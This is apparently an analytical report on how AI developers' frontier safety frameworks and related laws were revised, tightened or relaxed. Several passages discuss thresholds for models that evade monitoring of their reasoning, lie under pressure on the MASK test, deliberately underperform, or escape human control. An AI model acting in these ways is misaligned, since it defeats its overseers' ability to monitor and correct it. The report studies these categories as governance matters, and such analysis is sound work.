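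By adding a lower tier, Google effectively acknowledged that the CCLs alone didn't cover all the harm it wanted its framework to manage. This doesn't prove that it had set the CCLs too high, because Google meant them to identify only the worst dangers. In September 2025 Flynn and colleagues described "sharpening" the CCLs to pick out the threats that most needed strict treatment. Less than seven months later, Google wrote in a note added to the same post that it also wanted to spot less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI did the opposite in 2025 by removing the two levels below High.

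Google gives no casualty figures or other numbers to separate significant harm from severe harm, so it has a lot of discretion over which tier to put a model in. It also has no tracked level for cybersecurity, which is odd because Gemini models had been reaching alert thresholds in that area since 2025. Google says it may add more tracked levels later.

The stealth level's definition is almost word for word that of the first deceptive alignment CCL from version 2.0. Google originally classed this ability as one that could create a heightened risk of severe harm, then made it illustrative, and now lists it under significant but not severe harm. It is hard to see why the harm from a model that might "significantly" undermine human control is not classed as severe.

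In practice, though, the new level requires more of Google than version 3.0 did. Google must now periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches the level, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable without more safeguards, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring was the standard response to this ability in version 2.0, but now it depends on the assessment.

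Google removed the second deceptive alignment level, which covered models whose reasoning people could no longer usefully monitor, and nothing in version 3.1 replaces it. The next thresholds up in the combined domain are about accelerating or automating AI research. Google may have reasoned that stealth becomes severely dangerous only when a model also does much of the research, but a model could learn to evade monitoring before it can do that research. Google noted in the changelog that it had merged the two domains, but not that it had removed this threshold.

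### Stronger security and a change of numbering

In version 3.1, Google raised its recommended security for all three misuse thresholds from RAND's level 2 to its own standard, level 2+. The addition is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples of such measures include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and checking training data for signs of tampering. Anthropic did the opposite in May 2025, when it took sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 standard.

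Google recommends level 2+ as the minimum for the whole industry, but it can accept a lower level for its own models if it judges that level adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, therefore slightly overstates the change by describing it as a commitment to a higher standard.

A reader who compares only the level numbers would also miss an earlier change. In version 1.0, Google's "Security Level 2" corresponded roughly to RAND levels 3 to 4. From version 2.0, Google used RAND's numbers, so "level 2" in later versions is considerably weaker than in the first. Google hadn't assigned the old levels to particular CCLs, so it didn't break or formally relax a rule.

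### What Google softened or removed

*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a review of version 1.0, argued that Google had made very few commitments it could break. Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and it hadn't tied its safeguards to any test result. The review considered Google's testing plans reasonable. Its criticism of the rest was mostly fair, although one clause in version 1.0 came close to a promise.

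That clause covered a model that reached the early warning level before its safeguards were ready. Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL without suitable security. In version 2.0 the response "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one.

Part of the duty remains in the rules Google has had since version 3.0 for when the risk from a model at a CCL is acceptable. To continue developing the model, Google must have applied the recommended security or judged its existing security adequate. To release it, Google must also have reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level. Google would presumably have to delay a model that failed these tests. In version 3.1, Google tightened the rules slightly by deleting "for example" from the line introducing them. The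 phrase had made the rules sound optional.

The larger weakness is that Google can judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Version 2.0 already allowed Google to lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones, but its example was limited to cases where those models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0 Google replaced that condition, and now those models only need to have weaker security.

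Suppose a rival releases a poorly protected model that can greatly help with cyberattacks, thieves copy it, and someone uses it to shut down a power grid. The newer wording would let Google cite that model as a reason to protect its own less. The older wording would hardly have allowed this, because the rival's model had already contributed to serious harm. Unlike OpenAI's clause on rivals, Google's does not require a public announcement or safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's.

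Google made its dependence on competitors explicit in version 2.0. It called some of its safeguards recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopted something similar. It argued that one company's security does much less good if the others don't follow. Anthropic rewrote its policy on similar grounds a year later. In version 3.0, Google deleted the "may depend" sentence but kept the underlying argument, and it wrote the comparison with competitors into the rules for individual models.

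Google also dropped its 2024 plan to "take steps to forecast the arrival of CCLs". The launch post had mentioned a recent paper with predictions from expert forecasters, but the plan is missing from version 2.0 and both later versions. In version 3.1, Google goes further and says that it can't always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. This admission is honest, and OpenAI's experience with Astra supports it, but it is in some tension with the opening of the same document, which lists preparing plans in advance as a core part of any such framework.

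Google may also now move an alert threshold if a model sets off the alert but still seems far from the CCL. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But if Google doesn't publish each adjustment, an alert one year and none the next may mean only that the threshold changed.

Google has added to the framework's list of dangers, extended the security it recommends and brought internal use into its scope. But the history is hard to describe as mostly additions, because Google has also relaxed the clauses that would have let outsiders know when it must test, when it must stop and how much acceleration is too much.

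### The dispute over late reports

The best-known dispute about Google's conduct was over when it published its results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later it published the model card, which summarises the model's abilities and safety tests. Google told critics that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring them.

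None of the framework's four versions sets a deadline for publishing a report on a model. Google says only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A company could follow every version of the framework and still publish its test results months after release.

Google's defence matches a distinction in version 2.0, then in force. That version required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which excluded releases with significant restrictions on users or uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below every CCL, so Google didn't need a safety case for it anyway. But calling a wide release experimental doesn't make it less risky. In version 3.0, Google extended the rule to external deployments in general. Version 3.1 allows an exception to the usual capability assessment for low-risk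 releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if Google's internal reviewers approve.

Google has since published much more about its Gemini models than the framework obliges it to disclose. It issued the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms.

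## Meta, xAI and smaller developers

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both published frameworks in February 2025. Meta's framework originally described catastrophes, and the company later added test scores. xAI's original framework included test scores, which were later removed.

| Company | Version | Date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 428 |
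| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2) | 7 April 2026 | latest known |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft | 10 February 2025 | 191 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | 132 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | 182 |
| xAI | The same, rewritten | 30 June 2026 | latest known |

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can do. Meta (2025) started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked back to "threat scenarios" that could produce them. A model's rating depended on how much it would help someone carry out one of these scenarios. Meta reasoned that its thresholds should be "somewhat durable" because the outcomes people want to prevent mostly stay the same as capabilities change.

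This forecast held up for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. In version 2, Meta kept its three chemical and biological outcomes almost word for word but rewrote all three cyber outcomes. One had been a fully automated break-in at a large company with the best available defences. It is now a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, even if the target has only typical defences. The old wording described a capability more than an outcome, so Meta had not really followed its own method in that case.

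Meta also kept its list of dangers short in 2025, partly to avoid spreading its efforts across theoretical risks. Fourteen months later it added loss of control, which covers models that evade tests or monitoring, and AI research that moves too fast for the company to evaluate the results. In 2025 Meta wrote that the catastrophic outcomes in its framework "do not reflect" what its models could currently do, and in 2026 it changed this to "need not reflect".

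### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

In 2025 Meta classed a model as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. This test is very hard to meet when several companies have similar models. If three models could each guide a small group through making a known chemical weapon, the group could replace any one of them with another, so none would uniquely enable the attack. Meta's High threshold, for models that gave "significant uplift", would probably still have blocked the release, but nothing would have required Meta to stop development.

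Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* extends its earlier framework in two ways. A model is now also Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute to" a scenario, which is a much easier test to meet. Meta also now compares outcomes against a world without general-purpose AI. Previously, it counted only outcomes that people couldn't achieve with "existing tools and resources", which might have included other companies' AI.

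Meta softened the labels for its threshold responses more than the rule behind them. The label for Critical changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But in 2025 Meta already planned to add safeguards until the risk was moderate and then go ahead, and it still can't continue developing a Critical model until it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Meta clearly relaxed one safeguard, since it used to restrict a Critical model to a small number of experts and now promises only "heightened access controls".

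Version 2 also drops an odd procedure that let Meta lower a model's rating by revising the framework. If a model could carry out a threat scenario but Meta found some other barrier to the catastrophe, Meta would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and assess the model again. The model could then move down from Critical to High.

The framework's scope grew too. In 2025 Meta defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones available, although the framework's introduction also included models that match them. A company slightly behind the leaders might have had no model that qualified. The new definition includes any model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous", which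 was accurate on most of these points.

### Releasing model weights

In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing its models openly, letting anyone download the weights. Meta removed that sentence in version 2. It still lists the benefits of sharing weights, but only where sharing is consistent with the framework, and it treats open release as one of several options.

Meta also set stricter tests for open release. Once people have the weights, they can retrain a model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. Meta now says it will test such a model against attackers who retrain it, and will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. A model rated High would need safeguards that survive retraining. If nobody can build such safeguards, the rule effectively bans releasing the weights of High models, though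 Meta doesn't describe it that way.

### xAI's late framework

In its draft framework of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out (*xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, Çelebi, 2025). In July, xAI released its new leading model, Grok 4, without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The final framework came out on 20 August, 102 days late, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date.

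xAI's draft applied only to models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had started training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the draft would not have covered Grok 4 even if xAI had treated it as binding. The first model on xAI's list that began training after the draft was Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. xAI had replaced the draft by then, so it never applied to a released model.

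### What a score of 65% would have shown

xAI's draft was unusually specific. It named public tests and gave an example threshold for each, alongside an existing score. xAI stressed that these thresholds were only examples and that it would choose the real ones later.

| Test | Example threshold | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical virology) | 15% | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) |
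| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| ProtocolQA (repairing lab protocols) | 50% | 79% (human experts) |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

On four of the six tests, an existing model had already passed the threshold. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds, but didn't make clear whether testers would measure Grok with its safeguards on or off.

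Assuming safeguards are off, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already 17.2 points over the limit on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. A threshold set almost two years after a model passed it can't give advance notice of the next dangerous model. It would have put GPT-4 and every later model with as much biological knowledge in the same dangerous category, whatever the differences between them.

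If the safeguards are on and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model that knows as much as GPT-4 but refuses a random share r of the questions scores 0.822 × (1 − r). This falls below 0.65 when r > 1 − 0.65 / 0.822 ≈ 0.21, so the model could pass by refusing about one question in five and answering the rest as well as it can. Anyone who found a way around the refusals would get all of its knowledge. The threshold would therefore let through a model whose safeguards barely work, while applying it with the safeguards off would catch too many models.

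### The limit on lying

In the final version, xAI (2025) replaced the capability scores with two other numbers. xAI could deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. Neither number measures a capability, although METR counts xAI among the developers with capability thresholds.

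There is a reasonable case for dropping the biology scores, because a company that assumes its models have dangerous knowledge and relies on safeguards doesn't need a test to decide when to apply them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review on LessWrong, accepts this point but objects that an average refusal rate is little protection against someone who finds a reliable jailbreak. Someone without one might also succeed by repeatedly rephrasing a request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

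MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes but gives the opposite answer to the neutral question. xAI used a 50% limit on lying in this test as its threshold for the risk of losing control of a model. The review argues that willingness to lie for a user has little to do with whether a model pursues goals of its own, and that a model hiding such goals could answer honestly on the test. This seems right, and it would be a serious problem even if the limit were much lower.

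About a week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK. In the model card, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be good reasons to think the model was safe, but the framework had no exception for them, so the release broke xAI's rule as written.

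Grok 4.1, the next leading model, stayed narrowly under the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports MASK rates of 0.49 and 0.46 for Grok 4.1's two modes, compared with 0.43 for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a rate near one half is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The higher rate was only one point under the limit, so a different sample of similar questions could easily have put it over.

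### How xAI removed the numbers

In December 2025, xAI renamed its framework and tied it to a new California law, but kept both numerical thresholds (xAI, 2025). It also repeated its August plan to add thresholds based on other tests. Six months later, the framework had no numerical thresholds or named tests (xAI, 2026). xAI now decides whether a risk is "acceptable" by reviewing "risk tiers", which it doesn't describe.

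The numerical limit on lying lasted 314 days. Removing it probably made little difference to safety, because the limit was based on the wrong measure. But outsiders could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the limit only because it was a number, and they could not identify a similar breach under the new text. By the definitions used here, the removal therefore relaxed what outsiders can check.

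The June version also extends the framework to harmful manipulation, which xAI had already tested for in April, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In August and December 2025, xAI wrote that its models were less capable at hacking than a human professional, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. But in June 2026 it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift".

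xAI hasn't stopped measuring. The contents of xAI's later model card for Grok 4.6 include the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP and several hacking tests. Readers can still compare these scores from one model to the next, but they no longer know what score would make xAI hold a model back.

### Scores as a first filter

In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't good enough for definitive numerical measures of uplift. Version 2 of its framework has several numbers, and Meta uses the most important ones to decide which models need harder tests.

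In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges and ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta concludes that it is not High. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't deploy it before running more realistic tests, such as having it break into a whole corporate network without setting off an alarm. As with Anthropic's first replication tests, allowing ten attempts makes this first test fairly sensitive. If all the challenges are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model reaches 75% once it succeeds on about 13% of single attempts.

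A filter is a better use for a score that models will soon outgrow. When every new model passes the simple challenges, the filter stops saving Meta any work, but it doesn't let a dangerous model through. The same is true of Meta's checkpoint for loss of control. A model reaches it if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours. Leading models are well past that level, so they should all go on to the harder tests.

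Meta also uses scores as criteria for accepting a risk, with some of the same problems as xAI's. It asks for at least 40% on MASK, which would apparently allow a model to lie 60% of the time. In its biology example, a model must respond safely to 80% of dangerous requests, but only 40% when the user attempts a known jailbreak. By itself, the 40% threshold would allow a model to give unsafe answers to most jailbreak attempts. Meta calls these figures illustrative, and it separately requires strong evidence that the safeguards resist attack.

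### Frameworks with little history

The other seven developers in METR's comparison are Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. METR (2025) listed twelve policies in both March and December 2025. The December edition gives no version numbers for these seven developers' policies and quotes no revisions to them. It can't show whether the policies changed in 2026, but its excerpts show how likely each one was to need changing.

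METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver (a South Korean internet company), Cohere (which sells language models to businesses) and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The age of these three texts is no evidence of foresight, because they set no level that a model could have exceeded. Cohere's policy is mainly about existing harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so it may well still fit, but it contains very little prediction about future models. Naver has conditions for halting a deployment and NVIDIA for halting development, but without thresholds an outsider can't tell which model should have triggered them.

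Microsoft's thresholds are more demanding, and it now has models that could test them. One threshold applies to a model that can independently complete "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans". In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer tasks from real software projects. The first score might count as a vast majority, but the second clearly doesn't. The threshold is still sensible, and its wording can stay the same for a long time because Microsoft chooses which tests to use to judge whether a model meets it.

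Amazon's thresholds can last for other reasons. For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Its example of an existing tool is internet search, but if rivals' AI models also count, the baseline rises as those models improve. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided this by fixing their baselines. Amazon's threshold for AI research has probably lasted because no model has come near it. It requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.

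G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, called the two dangers in its framework, biological threats and cyberattacks, an "initial list". The list still had only those two when METR quoted it in December 2025, although most developers with thresholds also tracked automated AI research by then. G42 seems not to have revisited the list, though it may have kept it short deliberately.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published its policy in 2024. METR notes that the policy relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, as xAI's did. Some of its thresholds are also concrete. One is a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find unknown software flaws. Another is a good chance that a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. But Magic called these levels illustrative, and promised to develop detailed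 tests for them before it deployed "frontier coding models". Magic doesn't have to keep that promise until it decides that it has such a model, however far other companies' models have advanced. In December 2025 METR was still quoting the promise as a plan.

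## Laws that require revision and forecasts

Until 2025, developers could decide when to revise their frameworks and how much to explain. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to revise theirs, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. In Europe, developers that sign a code of practice also agree to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger.

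The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely. In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

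| Subject | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025, for duties that apply from 2 August 2025 |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Changes to explain | "Material" ones | "Material" ones | All |
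| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |
| Public text | Full framework, with redactions | Full framework, with redactions | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act as adopted, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |

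California and New York had both planned much larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis records a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's cuts from $10 million and $30 million. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Most developers would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

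### Which changes a company must explain

SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, and neither does the RAISE Act. The omission matters because a company will often think its own change is minor.

In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders and called the change a minor revision. It published the change and its reasons before the release, which is more than SB 53 would have required had it applied then. The law would have required no explanation unless the change was material, in which case Anthropic would have had until 13 June, 22 days after the release, to publish it.

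The European rule is stricter on this point. Signatories must keep a changelog that describes how and why they made every update, however small. They must also reassess their framework early if, for example, a serious incident or a new capability suggests that the risk from a model is no longer acceptable. The assessment must cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months and list any cases in which it didn't follow its framework.

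New York's RAISE Act may eventually require more than California's SB 53. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas SB 53 only requires the company to describe its approach. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, also gives a new state office the power to make rules. That office could presumably define which modifications are material.

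California's lawmakers also expected their threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. This seems wise, because a developer with better algorithms could use fewer than 10^26 operations to build a dangerous model, which the framework duties would not cover.

### The duty to forecast

The Code requires forecasts. Signatories sort each risk into tiers, which are much like capability thresholds. For every risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

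A company must define risk tiers for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so there is always something left to forecast. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template meant to show what a compliant framework might look like. The August version has a heading for estimated timelines and one cyber tier, which a model reaches if it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. In November, METR (2025) added a second tier at 40 hours.

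Tiers like these make a forecast easy to state and check. Going from 8 hours to 40 is a fivefold increase, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. If the length of the challenges models can solve doubles every four months, a new model will reach the 40-hour tier about nine months after one first reaches the 8-hour tier. If it doubles every seven months, that will take about sixteen months. These doubling times are only illustrations, but if a company published its own, readers could see whether it was too optimistic about either the trend or the starting point.

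A company can comply with the Code and still forecast badly. An estimate of "between three months and five years" would be very hard to get wrong but almost useless for planning. The Code encourages accuracy mainly indirectly, by requiring signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been when setting it. If the events a company forecasts keep happening earlier than it predicted, it should arguably become more cautious.

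The public may never see the estimates. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework, but signatories can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, and a forecast of the company's next big advance would often qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company calls the public summary of its European framework, contains no timelines. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework also contains no plan to forecast when its thresholds will be reached.

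Most company forecasts that outsiders can check are therefore voluntary. OpenAI's June 2025 forecast about biology came true in 29 days, and Anthropic's warning that it might "imminently" meet its AI research threshold came true in eight days. Both gave so little notice that the companies may have largely known the outcome already.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, when the next cyber level was the one its voluntary framework calls Critical. Seventy days later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it confirmed the finding 96 days after publication. A public estimate in May of when a model would reach Critical would have been a good test of OpenAI's foresight. If OpenAI gave the AI Office such an estimate, officials can now compare it with what happened.

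### OpenAI's legal framework beside its voluntary one

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its summary for the EU. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, but the two differ in some important ways.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
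| Dangers with levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Response | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has set standards | No safeguards assigned to particular tiers |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal compute thresholds | Models covered by the Californian and European rules |

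OpenAI lowered its threshold for severe financial damage by a factor of at least a hundred but hardly changed the capability levels. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattack and for weapons largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 60 people, but could help only experts. The harm is severe under the new definition, yet the model might still be in Tier 1, which includes "minor uplift" to experts. Google DeepMind dealt with a similar problem by adding lower, tracked levels.

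The weapons tiers are also narrower than their title. OpenAI's descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats.

The tiers for loss of control are the most useful addition. In 2025 OpenAI considered autonomy and the undermining of safeguards too immature to have thresholds. Now a model is in Tier 2 if it roughly equals a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It is in Tier 3 if it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement.

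The tiers have an odd gap between them. A model that works as well as an expert but can't evade detection is too capable for Tier 1, which is for models that don't approach expert ability, but it doesn't fully meet the description of Tier 2. Many useful models could fall into this gap. Rating ability and stealth separately would be clearer.

OpenAI's document seems to include harmful manipulation because of European rules, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but OpenAI gives none for harmful manipulation. The full version sent to the AI Office may have them. METR also left this part of its template blank in both editions, with a note telling developers to fill it in, which suggests that the requirement is hard to meet.

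Tier 3 for cyberattack matches Critical, so Astra would have reached it in September. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, but the May document has none above Tier 3, so OpenAI would need to write a fourth. It doesn't appear to have published one by 5 December. The public text also doesn't specify the safeguards for Tier 3, although the Code calls for at least a high-level description. By meeting this requirement, OpenAI could have filled the gap in its voluntary framework before Astra arrived.

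At OpenAI, senior staff or the Safety Advisory Group can propose an update to the framework, and the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material updates go to two boards or their committees. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days, but only for material updates, so its public disclosure follows the weaker American rule. The company will also assess the whole document at least once every 12 months.

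### What the split leaves unprotected

Anthropic was the first to separate its legal and voluntary documents. *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 19 December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, California's AI safety law. Anthropic called the new document its Frontier Compliance Framework and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy.

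This may explain why Anthropic dropped cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy two months later, a change that puzzled GovAI. The compliance framework already covered them. In the February rewrite, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and would meet other legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic had therefore not stopped managing those risks, but someone who read only the voluntary policy could easily think it had.

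The split is useful because it lets a company experiment more freely in a voluntary policy and promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. If every ambitious promise were enforceable, companies would probably make fewer of them.

The split also determines which promises the state can enforce. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document, so the state probably can't enforce its promise to halt development at Critical, which is only in the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general might disagree, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith,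 so a company that breaks a voluntary promise still can't knowingly claim to have kept it.

Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. On 24 February, 54 days after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its much older promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and explained the change openly and at length. SB 53 had little to do with that openness, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and the company had been publishing changelogs for years.

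### Quieter changes or vaguer promises

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is less encouraging. Despite the new laws, the company relaxed its framework by removing a threshold and didn't mention the removal in the changelog. If that framework is also the one Google uses to comply with those laws, and the removal was material, the company should have justified it.

The best evidence that legal duties encourage vagueness comes from xAI, which tied its main framework to SB 53 two days before the law took effect. From January, if xAI had again breached its numerical limit on lying, as it did in August 2025, it could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million. xAI removed the limit on 30 June, after 180 days under the law.

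xAI's decision to drop the measure is consistent with trying to reduce its legal exposure, but doesn't prove that motive, since the measure was poor and xAI had reason to drop it anyway. In April 2026, Meta instead added test scores, but it called many of them illustrative, which makes it harder to show that the company has broken a rule.

OpenAI's documents fit both explanations. OpenAI seems to have written down tiers for loss of control because of the law, having previously avoided them. But the company's legal text has no equivalent of the halt clause, and it says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, which is harder to enforce than a firmer promise.

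The laws probably make it riskier for a company to stay silent, but also riskier to make precise promises. They punish a company for breaking a clear rule but not for replacing it with a vague one, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers does the most to counter this, but its effect is hard to judge while the full frameworks are confidential. California could learn more from the annual reviews once SB 53 has been in force for a full year, on 1 January 2027, but the law doesn't require a company to publish a review that leads to no changes.

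## How long the clauses lasted, and which kinds changed

Most frameworks are dated, so we can compare how long different kinds of clause lasted. The table covers 33 clauses that ended, either because the company changed or dropped them or because a model reached the level they described. A clause marked "Reached" may have worked as intended, as when the High threshold in biology led OpenAI to add safeguards. A dash means that the company seems to have published no specific reason.

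| Kind | Clause | Written | Ended | Days | Direction | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | OpenAI: persuasion | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | Outside its criteria for severe harm |
| Category | OpenAI: self-replication | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | Threat models immature |
| Category | OpenAI: nuclear and radiological weapons | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | Full study needs classified work |
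| Category | Anthropic: nuclear and radiological weapons | 15 Oct 2024 | 24 Feb 2026 | 497 | Relaxation | – |
| Category | Google DeepMind: autonomy | 17 May 2024 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Both | New section covered most of the risk |
| Threshold | Anthropic: self-replication | 19 Sep 2023 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Relaxation | Level did not call for ASL-3 |
| Threshold | Anthropic: AI research, first wording | 15 Oct 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | Clarification | To match safeguards to each level |
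| Threshold | Anthropic: AI research, second wording | 31 Mar 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 330 | Relaxation | Part of the wider rewrite |
| Threshold | Anthropic: AI research, third wording | 24 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Unclear | Closer match to its intent |
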